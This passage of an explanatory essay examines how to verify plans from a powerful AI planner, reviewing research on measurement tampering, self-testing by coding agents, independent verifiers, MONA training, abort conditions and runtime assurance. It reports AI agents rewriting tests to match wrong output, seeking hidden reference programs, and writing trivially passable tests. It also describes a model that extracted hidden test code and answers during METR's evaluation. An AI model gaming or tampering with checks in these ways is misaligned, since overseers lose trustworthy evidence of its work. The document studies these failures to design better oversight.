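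These planners obscured their goals because researchers had instructed them to, and the test problems were tiny, with at most 96 possible actions. But the robot had to work with whatever sensors the observer had, while under the proposed rule the planner would choose the sensors as well.

### When the measurements themselves are false

In measurement tampering, somebody interferes with the readings, which could have been accurate in all the cases so far. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and an AI system that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show. The system might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. Its prediction is the same in both cases, although it probably has to represent the difference internally to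 predict so well.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether researchers could extract that difference. They created four datasets, each with a *trusted* and an *untrusted* part. The trusted part contains simple cases that people understand, in which the measurements always match the real outcome. The untrusted part also contains harder cases, and in some of these every measurement looks good although the outcome is bad. For the water plan, small changes to the old treatment might be trusted cases, and the planner's new treatment would be an untrusted one.

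The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of fake successes. They didn't label which untrusted cases were fake, because in practice nobody would know. A detector's score was the probability that it ranked a real success above a fake one, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they trained another detector on the true answers.

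| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Detection results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | The list's shine, hardness and printed contents | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI system in a story really meets its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Three techniques beat the baselines, but stayed far from perfect |
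| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Whether the edited text has three matching features | The best technique beat the baselines, but fell well short of the detector trained on true answers |
| Function correctness | Whether a program does its job | Results of test cases | No technique improved much on the baselines |

It isn't clear how good the diamond results were, because the paper's summary table shows four techniques coming close to the detector trained on true answers, but according to its main text, none did. The stories come closest to reviewing a plan, but they don't test anyone's ability to judge events in the world, because GPT-4 wrote them and decided both what the auditor would find and whether the target was really met.

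The technique that did best on most of the datasets relied on examples of failed tampering. If somebody fakes the picture on one camera and forgets the other, the two will disagree, whereas a plan that fails without tampering is more likely to make every measurement bad. Roger and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements. The classifier could sometimes also recognise cases in which the tampering had succeeded completely. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the work, calls this technique probably useful but not robust.

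A water board could use the same idea without looking inside the planner. If lead is low at the 50 sampled taps but high in tests that a school arranged itself, the board should find out why before averaging the results.

This helps much less against a planner that picks weak observables, because such a planner leaves every measurement intact, so there is no failed tampering attempt to find. The function dataset comes closest to that situation. In one example, a program that should add two numbers instead doubles the first, but it passes both tests because they are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The techniques did poorly on this dataset, but Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to models too weak to predict the test results or judge the programs. Researchers have since experimented with tests that AI systems write for their own code, which more closely resemble self-chosen checks.

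A later reviewer of the post doubted that people could build robust, overlapping measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. Lead in water is one of the easier cases, since taps, blood tests and pipe samples all provide evidence. It is harder to find three separate ways to measure whether a loan guarantee is helping a city. The reviewer was also disappointed that so few researchers had taken up the benchmark.

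*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up by the same team, connects the problem to research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. The team argues that detecting tampering should be easier than solving the general problem. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address a difficulty with the trusted cases. Good measurements and good outcomes always occur together in these cases, so the data can't show which of the two a model has learned to recognise. They propose having the model learn several candidate concepts instead of settling on one.

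Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a related approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer normally when a prompt contained one kind of name, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another, such as Bob. They then trained detectors on the models' internal activity during easy, normal questions and tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty rule on hard ones. When the detectors were also given unlabelled test cases, the best method scored an average of 0.94 on one model but only 0.79 on another, where 0.5 is chance. No method worked for every model and task.

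Replacing the original two names with 32 usually made detection harder. The earlier detectors had apparently relied on a weak observable, the names "Alice" and "Bob", instead of on how the model reached its answer. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, which describes related experiments at the research group EleutherAI, reports that more elaborate methods didn't consistently beat simpler ones and that detectors did better when they examined a whole batch of cases together.

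*RH-Detect* (2026) tests how well existing language models, without extra training, can spot reward hacking, which means satisfying an evaluation without doing the intended task. It combines relevant examples from eleven public datasets. A board could have such a model read the water plan without access to the planner's internals. The model might well flag a range of 1 to 14. It would be less likely to mention the crust if nothing in the plan or in its own training suggested that the crust mattered.

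## Whether someone other than the planner should choose the observables

A water board that worries about the planner gaming the checkpoints could have the city's health department set them. The planner would still write the plan and predict the readings, but the department would decide which taps to sample, when to sample them and which results stop the work.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, take this middle position for software. They argue that the tests an AI agent writes for its own program should never count by themselves as evidence that the program works. They want a separate verifier that hasn't seen the agent's reasoning and gains nothing if the program passes, and that the agent's own process can't start, configure or stop.

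The closest evidence also comes from software. AI agents routinely test their own code, and researchers can then run other tests that the agents never saw. Nobody seems to have done anything comparable with plans for a city.

### How much a passing self-test is worth

Sion and April define an *evaluation gap*:

gap = Pr(program passes the visible tests) − Pr(program passes the hidden tests)

If 90% of an agent's programs pass the tests it can see and 60% pass the hidden ones, the gap is 30 percentage points. Both sets of tests have to come from the same specification, or the gap will include requirements that nobody told the agent about. The only gap in a pilot experiment by Sion and April came from such requirements.

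Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, ran a related comparison on work done in steps. They gave ten coding agents 73 tasks, each of which asked for a software feature in 2 to 10 steps, with every step building on the agent's own earlier code. The agents could run any tests they liked. After each step, the researchers ran hidden tests and told the agents nothing about the results. This setup is quite close to a plan whose planner runs its own checkpoints.

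The agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. The table gives the share of stages that passed the hidden tests of new behaviour. Hard tasks might cause both kinds of test to fail, so the last column compares only agents working on the same stage of the same task.

| What the agent's own checks did | Passed hidden tests | Passed, same task and stage |
|---|---|---|
| Last self-test passed | 52.7% | 52.9% |
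| Last self-test failed | 45.2% | 47.9% |
| Checks covered all stated requirements | 54.9% | 50.4% |
| Checks covered only some requirements | 42.1% | 38.5% |
| All stages | 50.4% | |

A passing self-test therefore raised the chance of success from 50.4% to 52.7%. In terms of odds, it multiplied them by

(0.527 / 0.473) / (0.504 / 0.496) ≈ 1.10

These self-tests were much closer to the weak observable in the earlier calculation, which multiplied the odds by 1.03, than to the strong one, which multiplied them by 4.9. Broad coverage made more difference than a passing result, but 45% of the stages with full coverage still failed.

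The self-tests were least reliable after something had already gone wrong. Among stages that followed a failed stage and ended with a passing self-test, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests. In 94.9% of the stages that came after an error, agents didn't notice it. When their own last test failed, they dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 of 367 cases, and they checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321. A planner that did the same with the water plan would attribute a reading of 9 to laboratory error and continue.

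A few of the failures may be less serious than they look. In 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests didn't compile, often because the agent had used a different name or type from the one the tests expected. But the specifications had given the agents about three quarters of the missing names.

Even an independent test of each stage can miss a fault in the whole. Of 273 runs that passed the hidden tests for their final stage, 69 failed a separate test of the complete feature. A health department that chose a good check for each row of the water plan would still need to check the whole plan.

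### How self-chosen tests go wrong

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines why agents' own tests miss errors. Its tasks come from finite element analysis, which predicts how a solid object bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving equations for them. A faulty program of this kind can produce smooth, plausible numbers, so it resembles a bad water plan more closely than a crashing program does.

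The agents could run and test their code before submitting it. Hamdi and colleagues collected 249 submissions that disagreed with a reference program and sorted the self-checking failures into six kinds, several of which could occur in one submission.

| What was wrong with the agent's checks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They covered too few cases | 73.1% | The agent tested only a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
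| They relied on general properties | 70.3% | The agent took the symmetry of a matrix as a sign that the method was right |
| They shared an assumption or error with the program | 28.5% | The agent misread a material property and used the misreading on both sides |
| The agent changed a test, or how it read the result, to fit | 12.0% | It replaced a correct expected stress with a sum that matched its wrong output |
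| The agent changed the program after the last test | 6.0% | Its untested revision gave negative values for accumulated strain |
| They would accept almost anything | 4.4% | The permitted error was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

These percentages describe failed submissions only, so they don't show how often self-checking works. They are also rough, because three AI judges agreed on every label for only 104 of the 249 submissions, and a fourth model decided the rest.

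Several of the six have an obvious counterpart in the water plan. The permitted error that would accept zero corresponds to a predicted range of 1 to 14. A planner that rewrites its range after a reading of 9 does what the agent did with the expected stress. The 28.5% are the most worrying when a planner chooses its own observables, because more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. In those cases, the agent compared its program with reference calculations that rested on the same unvalidated assumption or contained the same error, so the results matched. Likewise, a planner whose model leaves out the crust won't propose measuring it.

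### Mistakes and cheating need different remedies

Most of this looks like honest error, since the agents in the two studies seem to have believed their own tests. The rewritten expected stress is a borderline case. However, Hamdi and colleagues saw some agents try to find the reference programs during preliminary runs, and isolated the agents from those files before the main experiment.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wanted to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code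 that contained the expected answer.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Discarding the contaminated attempts didn't solve the problem, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A health department might be in the same position if it discovered in month six that the utility had known which taps would be sampled. It could discard the readings, but it couldn't go back and take the ones it needed.

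Measures against honest error can make gaming easier. Telling a planner exactly which check it failed and why helps an honest planner, but one that games its checks can use the same information to tailor its plan to them. Sion and April's compromise is for the verifier to report the input that caused a failure and the requirement it broke, without showing the test itself.

### What carries over to a city

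The shared errors should also occur in physical plans, because they come from using one model of the world to write both the plan and its checks. Incomplete coverage is probably worse for a city. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages where an agent's checks addressed every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, a specification had explicitly stated what the agent got wrong, but nobody can give a planner a specification of everything that old pipes might do.

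Like a chip buyer, a software tester can run many tests before relying on the product, but the city can't. The health department also has no reference city with known right answers, so it can't calculate its own version of the 52.7%.

One clear advantage of physical measurement is that the planner can't access a water sample in the department's laboratory, provided that it doesn't manage the sampling schedule or the database of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, could access hidden test material because its own code ran in the evaluation environment.

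### Rival planners and separate testers

Drexler's competing planners could each propose observables for the others' plans, or that could be a critic's only task. In a similar setup, Hamdi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write each program and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 test it. The tester could run the program but not read its source code, and only the tester could approve the submission.

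With this pair, the chance that three attempts at the same task would all succeed averaged 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra alone and 79.4% for Fable alone. But the models working alone couldn't execute any code, so some of the improvement may come from being able to run it. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and say it should be repeated with equal computing budgets. Across both ways of assigning the two models to the roles, 16 of the 170 submissions the tester approved were wrong.

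In one run with the roles reversed, Fable wrote a program for a stretchy material and checked it against a known solution. The match was almost perfect, but when Astra tried other loads and other ways of dividing up the material, it found errors that took two rounds of correction to fix. A planner whose forecast comes true in the first tenth of the network has passed a similar check, which could also miss errors.

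The system that is best at building something may not be the best at testing it. When models had to write code without running it, Fable had the highest success rate at writing programs, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of Astra's. So even a board sure it had found the best planner would have reason to ask another system for the observables.

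Sion and April found that the tester doesn't need to be a different model from the builder. They planted 46 faults in three small software services. The builder's tests of its own program caught 85.1% of the faults on average, while tests written by a copy of the same model in a fresh conversation caught 95.4%. The builder's programs had been correct in all 15 runs, so there was no evaluation gap. But the builder hadn't tested certain subtle interactions that it had handled correctly, so its tests would have missed a later change that broke them.

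A verifier from another company also caught 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests. This is surprising if copies of one model share their blind spots, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests. But Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and the outside one may have been a weaker tester. The planted faults also broke rules stated in the specification, so a careful second reading could reveal them, whereas careful reading can't reveal how the crust will behave.

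The fresh copy wrote tests before it saw the program, and those tests caught most of the faults it found. This suggests that the board should ask the second system what could go wrong and what to measure before showing it the first planner's list.

The computing cost is small, at about 77 cents per run for Hamdi and colleagues' pair of agents. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a rule had released programs only when every one of the fresh copy's tests passed, it would have blocked correct programs in 14 of Sion and April's 15 runs. Many of these blocks would have occurred because the researchers' software couldn't run one type of test and recorded it as a failure. With that fixed, the rule would still have blocked correct programs in eight runs.

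It doesn't take many careless checks to cause this. If critics add 20 checks to the water plan, and a safe plan has an independent 5% chance of failing each one, the share of safe plans that fail at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A rival planner that gains business when the first plan stops would have an incentive to propose checks that are likely to stop it, so someone with no stake in either plan should decide which proposed checks to accept.

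In *Beyond Code Generation*, a survey of evidence from the software industry, Bhati (2026) asks what independent evidence is left when one model writes a change and another approves it. Bhati recommends combining different kinds of evidence and requiring more kinds where the risk is higher. For the water plan, the evidence might come from tap samples, lengths of old pipe and blood tests.

### Hidden and randomly drawn checks

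A secret check can't influence the plan, but it conflicts with the proposed rule because the planner can't predict the result of a measurement it hasn't been told about.

One way to avoid this problem is to ask for more predictions than anyone intends to check. After the planner submits its plan, the health department lists 40 things it could measure, and the planner predicts all 40. In week 4, the department randomly picks 8 of them to check. The planner can't concentrate on looking good on those 8, because nobody knows which they are until the work is done. This method also has an advantage over the hidden tests that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed, because there is no secret list to steal before the draw.

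The price is that the draw can miss. If only two of the 40 measurements would reveal the failure, the chance that a draw of 8 includes at least one of them is

1 − (32 × 31) / (40 × 39) ≈ 36%

Drawing a new sample at each of four checkpoints raises the chance of catching the failure to 84%, if the failure stays visible throughout, but the fourth checkpoint isn't until week 16. Measuring all 40 observables would catch the failure in week 4 at five times the cost. The planner's 40 predictions cost almost nothing by comparison, so the department's measurement budget limits how many observables can be checked.

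Drawing the taps at random is simpler and probably more useful. In the earlier example, the utility gave filters to the 50 households whose water it was about to test. If the department instead drew 50 taps at random in week 4 from the 5,000 homes with lead pipes, filters in 50 homes would affect an average of only 0.5 out of the 50 sampled taps. To be sure of affecting the whole sample, the utility would have to fit filters in all 5,000 homes, which would protect the people living there.

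Random sampling also has drawbacks. The department can't compare a tap's readings from before and after the switch unless it sampled that tap beforehand. Some households will refuse to let anyone in, and if those are mostly homes with old plumbing, the sample is no longer random.

### Separate measurement and reporting

Besides choosing an observable, someone has to measure it and someone has to report the measurement. Clinical trials show what can happen when people with a stake in the result do all three.

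Before a trial starts, researchers register its *outcomes*, the measurements by which they will judge the treatment. The registry is public and dated, so a registered trial resembles a plan that names its observables in advance. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) took every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and compared each report with the outcomes the trial's researchers had specified beforehand.

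Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies. The reports correctly gave 76.3% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. Goldacre and colleagues counted disclosed changes as correct, since there are often good reasons to change an outcome, so the discrepancies include only changes that readers weren't told about.

The project made no claims about motive. It cites a review in which eight earlier studies had examined whether switching outcomes made results more impressive. They found that switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it had no space for all the secondary outcomes. *COMPare* contrasts this with the average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes reported per trial.

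In the persuasion model, the limits on a planner depend on the planner committing to one test, and the trials show that a dated public record doesn't guarantee that commitment. The record makes changes detectable, but someone still has to check for them and get others to listen. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals 58 correction letters, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter they received.

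For the water plan, the department would take the samples, send them to a laboratory it chose and publish every reading next to the original prediction. If the planner revised a row, both versions would stay published. The city would pay for samplers, laboratory time and an official to compare the versions. That seems cheap for a water supply but might not be for smaller plans.

The outside measurer may also not be fully independent. METR relied on OpenAI for access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and says its conclusions didn't change as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A health department might similarly depend on the utility for pipe maps and access to the works.

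None of this rescues a badly chosen observable, such as the chemical's concentration at the treatment works.

### Training that doesn't reward later checkpoints

Developers could also try to remove the planner's reason to choose easy checks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a system learns to prepare the ground for later rewards. If *r*ᵢ is the reward at step *i*, training favours whatever makes the total over the whole run large:

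*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

Under MONA, training at step *i* takes account of only

*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as sensible.

One of the MONA experiments closely matches the problem of self-chosen checks. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that was scored against those tests. The model also earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, but not for tests that covered the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured score rose, but its programs did poorly on held-out tests. With MONA, the model earned no reward at the test-writing step for making the programming step easier. Its programs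 scored lower on its own tests and much higher on the held-out ones.

MONA removes the incentive to make the week 4 checkpoint easy to pass, but it doesn't address gaming that takes only one step. A planner usually presents its plan and observables together, and reviewers approve or reject them right away. If a weak check with a confident explanation wins approval, training will reinforce it immediately, so the planner still has an incentive to make its plan look well checked.

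MONA also restricts what a planner can learn. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained this way won't learn excellent strategies that its overseers can't understand, though those strategies are the reason anyone would want a superhuman planner. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because the risks it guards against are still limited.

MONA has a less obvious drawback for checkpoints, because the overseer's judgement must not depend on how the action turned out. When Farquhar and colleagues let it depend on outcomes, the gaming could return. Developers who used MONA therefore could not reward a planner because its forecast for week 4 came true. The board could still use the week 4 reading to stop the plan, but the developers would lose the most natural way to train a planner to forecast well.

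### When outsiders don't know what to measure

All these remedies except MONA need someone other than the planner who can tell a good check from a bad one. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this. Each agent received the instructions and working environment for a task and had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. The 222 tasks included calling the right software tools, serving a bank's customers and repairing code.

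The 19 models in the main comparison rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of the valid solutions. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, at least 87.9% of each model's rejections of valid solutions came from checking programs that rejected everything they were given.

In one bank task, the agent wrote a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless one that only looks up a customer's past disputes. Its program then rejected all nine valid solutions because each used that tool. The agent didn't catch the problem in testing because its trial solution didn't use the tool.

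The health department could make the same mistake by insisting that the water's acidity stay unchanged when the new treatment works by changing it. The more unusual a good plan is, the more likely it is to break a rule that an outsider thought was obvious. For lead in drinking water, wrongly stopping a plan may be the better error, since that delays it by months, while wrongly approving one can harm children. But the delay also matters if the old treatment is more dangerous than the new one.

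People make such mistakes too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from published collections and dropped 45 because their official checking procedures were faulty. In 35 of those, the procedure counted tests as passed when they hadn't run. The people who wrote these procedures had as much time as they wanted and knew what a correct solution looked like.

The department can rely less on chemistry if it starts from what the city wants to protect. Sion and April propose that, before any program exists, people approve a list of guarantees, along with the evidence each one requires and any open questions. For the water supply, the list could cover lead in every district, bacteria, taste and pressure. Writing it takes ordinary knowledge of what can be wrong with water, and the planner can't shape it because there isn't a plan yet.

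The planner may still be the only one who knows about the crust, so the department should ask it for every way the plan could fail and treat its answer as suggestions to choose from and add to. An honest planner would probably mention the crust. If it doesn't, and no rival or chemist thinks of it either, a random draw won't include it and a separate laboratory won't test for it. The department could still watch for illness among the people who drink the water, which would reveal some failures nobody had listed, but only after people had become ill.

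## Whether an abort condition can fire in time and stop safely

By the time people fall ill, it is too late to protect them by stopping the plan. An abort condition prevents harm only if the utility can finish stopping before the point of no return. Counting from the moment something goes wrong, this requires

detection delay + decision time + abort time < time to the point of no return

The decision time runs from the bad reading to the order to stop. The abort time runs from that order until the abort action has worked, which in the water plan means until the old chemical has reached the far end of the affected pipes.

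Car makers must satisfy nearly the same inequality. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the safety standard ISO 26262 requires the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state to be shorter than the time between the fault and the hazardous event it would cause.

In the two-variable model of the pipes, suppose the damage to the crust becomes permanent once *x*₂ reaches 2, twice its starting value. At 10% growth a week, this happens in week 8. The lead readings, as calculated earlier, don't trigger the alarm until week 12, which is four weeks too late even if the board decides instantly and the old chemical works at once. Judging all the readings together would move the alarm up only to week 9, and the original row's abort threshold of 8 parts per billion would delay it to week 17.

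### Two ways to get an earlier alarm

The board could lower the alarm level from two parts per billion above the predicted reading to half a part. The excess lead passes 0.5 in week 5. If the board then takes a week to decide and the utility takes another week to switch back, they finish in week 7, with the damage at 1.95. This works only if somebody checks the readings every week. At a checkpoint in week 4, the excess would be 0.46, just under the alarm level, and the next checkpoint would be in week 8.

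The lower alarm also goes off constantly when nothing is wrong. In a healthy network, where each reading is off by about 1, random error pushes a reading more than 2 above the prediction about 2.3% of the time, and more than 0.5 above it about 31% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in twelve weekly readings is therefore

1 − 0.977¹² ≈ 24%

with the higher line and

1 − 0.691¹² ≈ 99%

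with the lower one. By week 7, the lower alarm would have sounded in about 99% of damaged networks and 92% of healthy ones, so hearing it multiplies the odds of damage by only 1.07. The board would get its warning in time but would have almost no reason to believe it.

The other fix is to cut out lengths of pipe and measure the lining directly. Suppose a laboratory can measure the damage with an error of about 0.25, and the board sets the alarm at 0.75. The damage in week 1 is already 1.1, so the first sample would probably reveal it.

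| Abort condition | Week the true value passes it | Time left before the damage is permanent | Chance of a false alarm in 12 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead 2 parts per billion above prediction | 12 | None | 24% |
| Lead 0.5 parts per billion above prediction | 5 | About 2 weeks | 99% |
| Damage to the lining above 0.75 | 1 | About 6 weeks | 2% |

Digging up pipes costs more than filling bottles, and a sample provides information only about the street it came from. But a better observable has given eleven more weeks of warning and reduced false alarms. Moving the threshold on a poor observable only reduces late alarms by adding false ones, or the reverse.

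### Repeated looks in clinical trials

The false alarms accumulate partly because the board checks twelve times. Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers check the results while patients are still enrolling. If researchers test a useless drug once, at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. If they run the same test at four evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 13%.

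Statisticians deal with this by making each look stricter. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed what became one of the standard sets of boundaries. The trial measures the difference between the treated and untreated groups in units of its expected random error. With *K* planned looks, it stops at look *k* if the difference exceeds

*C* × √(*K* / *k*)

where *C* keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. With four looks, *C* is about 2.02, so the boundaries are 4.05, 2.86, 2.34 and 2.02. A trial that runs to the end faces almost the same test as one with a single look, which needs 1.96. Stopping early takes overwhelming evidence.

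This schedule suits a trial of whether a drug works, because early data are sparse and a premature claim could mislead doctors for years. It would work poorly for the water board, because stopping helps only in the early weeks. For this reason, trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

The board could still adopt the idea of fixing its total allowance of false alarms beforehand, and use it all before the point of no return. The lead readings would still trigger the alarm too late. Even if the board used its whole 24% allowance in the first seven weeks, the alarm threshold could drop only to about 1.8, which the excess lead doesn't pass until week 11.

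Large trials also give the interim results to an independent monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians, and the people running the trial usually don't see them. The committee treats the boundaries as guidance, weighs them against side effects and evidence from other trials, and recommends whether to continue. A city could appoint a similar group with authority to stop the plan between board meetings, which would shorten the decision time if its members were willing to use that authority.

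### How long people need to respond

Chemical engineers refuse to count some alarms as protection at all, because nobody could respond to them in time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, first estimate the time available as

(value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) / rate of change

and then check it with a simulation. Within that time, an operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Industry guidance recommends a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes. In a simulated plant, one alarm sounded when the gas leaving a compressor reached 80°C, and the compressor's limit was 120°C. That alarm and two others left far less time than the guidance recommends, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that they couldn't serve as a layer of protection.

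An alarm in week 5 doesn't protect a city whose board meets once a month unless the abort condition takes effect without a vote.

The formula can also give false reassurance if someone applies it to the wrong variable. In week 12, lead at the taps is about 6 parts per billion and rising by 0.31 a week, so the board seems to have 29 weeks before lead reaches the US action level of 15. A simulation that allowed for the accelerating damage would cut this to 14 weeks. Both estimates track lead instead of the crust, which had already passed its point of no return in week 8.

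One difficulty is deciding when to start counting the time available. The international standard quoted in EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* counts from the original failure. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts from when the automatic safety function trips, because the time of the original failure may be impossible to determine. Counting from the original failure is safer for slow, hidden damage, but someone has to estimate how early the damage could have begun.

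Dearden also discusses a rule of thumb that a safety function should respond in less than half the time available. The margin allows for wear, since valves stick and sensors become slower. He calculates that it would cover a response time that grew by about 7% a year for ten years. A city's ability to switch back can decay too, for example if the supplier of the old chemical closes or the staff who knew the old process retire. The utility would have to rehearse the abort action while the plan is under way to know how long it now takes.

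### Why stopping is different from safety

An order to stop may leave the harmful part of a plan running. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI system told to paint a car pink. It starts by building tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. A shutdown button might switch off the AI system but leave the machines running. With an abort button, the system would have built the machines to quietly destroy themselves on command.

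Under this definition, a plan is abortable if, at any time during the plan, the part already carried out and the abort action would together have very little effect on the world. A planner therefore has to build the machines with the abort action in mind from the start and can't add it to a finished design.

The water plan fails this test once the crust has thinned. Shutting off the new chemical stops the crust from dissolving, but the old chemical may not protect a pipe whose crust is already thin. To meet the definition, the abort action would also have to restore the crust or replace the pipe. Even that would not remove the lead people had already drunk, so the definition is probably too strict for most plans that affect people's health. A reviewer could use a weaker version and ask what harm would remain after the abort action.

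According to *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), the car safety standard ISO 26262 treats a safe state as a way of operating without unreasonable risk after a failure, though other standards define it differently. Under the ISO definition, stopping is not always enough, since a car stopped in the fast lane wouldn't qualify, while one parked on the hard shoulder usually would.

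### A monitor, a switching rule and a trusted backup

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter jet over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover. At about the third order, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

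*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce *runtime assurance*. A primary controller, which can be a person or an AI system, normally operates the machine. A monitor checks for trouble, and a switching rule determines when a simpler backup takes over. The safety argument rests on the monitor, the switching rule and the backup. This would appeal to a board with a superhuman planner, because engineers don't have to understand the primary controller and their job gets no harder when it becomes more complex.

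Like the car monitor that Mitsch and Platzer describe, this one has to check whether there is still room to stop. Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a car approaching a wall. If its brakes can slow it by at most one unit of speed per unit of time, its highest safe speed at distance *d* from the wall is

√(2*d*)

For the crust, if deciding and switching back together take *n* weeks, the state is safe only while

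*x*₂ × 1.1ⁿ < 2

If *n* is 2, the damage must be below about 1.65 when the alarm sounds, and week 5 is the last week it is below that level.

The switching rule has to act while the backup can still succeed, but not so early that it keeps interrupting good work. For the F-16 system, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds to spare wouldn't be a nuisance. A designer can use such a small margin when the physics of the dive is well known. The water board would need a much larger margin, because nobody knows the point of no return that precisely.

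The rule must also specify when the primary controller regains control. It can return control as soon as the readings look safe, or keep the backup in control until some further condition is met. A water board should probably choose the second option and keep the old treatment until someone has explained the bad reading.

The backup has to keep the system safe indefinitely from every state in which the switch might activate it. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, call this set of states the high assurance region. The F-16's backup is a single manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance and pilots already knew. The city's backup is its old treatment, which has a long record on pipes with an intact crust, but nobody has tested it on pipes that the new chemical has already changed. The plan may be taking the pipes out of the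 region in which the backup works, with no reading to show it.

The backup's equipment must also work. Akintoye and Harrow recall the Buncefield oil depot in England, where a level sensor failed and the alarm never sounded. A separate safety switch should then have shut off the flow, but it failed too, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

Abate and colleagues allow the primary controller to leave the high assurance region only with a verified route back. Before each step, the controller must propose a series of further steps that leads back, and a separate program must verify the route by working out every state the system could reach. The program stores that route and carries it out if the controller can't produce a valid one next time.

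A version of the proposed rule could work the same way. Before approving each stage, the board would require a return route from the state that stage would leave the city in, and have someone else check it. The board would not need to understand the planner's reasoning about why the new treatment works, but the return route would still depend on a model of the pipes.

### Safety certificates for agents that use tools

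*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents that send email, delete files or move money. A filter sits between an agent and its tools, with a certificate that gives an upper limit on the probability that any agent behind the filter causes irreversible harm during a task of limited length. This limit holds with a stated level of confidence, such as 95%.

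To build the filter, engineers first reduce the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. Logs of earlier runs show how often each action led from one situation to another. Because the logs are limited, the method keeps a whole set of probabilities that could plausibly have produced them. The greatest risk with *k* actions left, starting from situation *s*, is then

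*V*ₖ(*s*) = max Σ *q*(*s*′) × *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)

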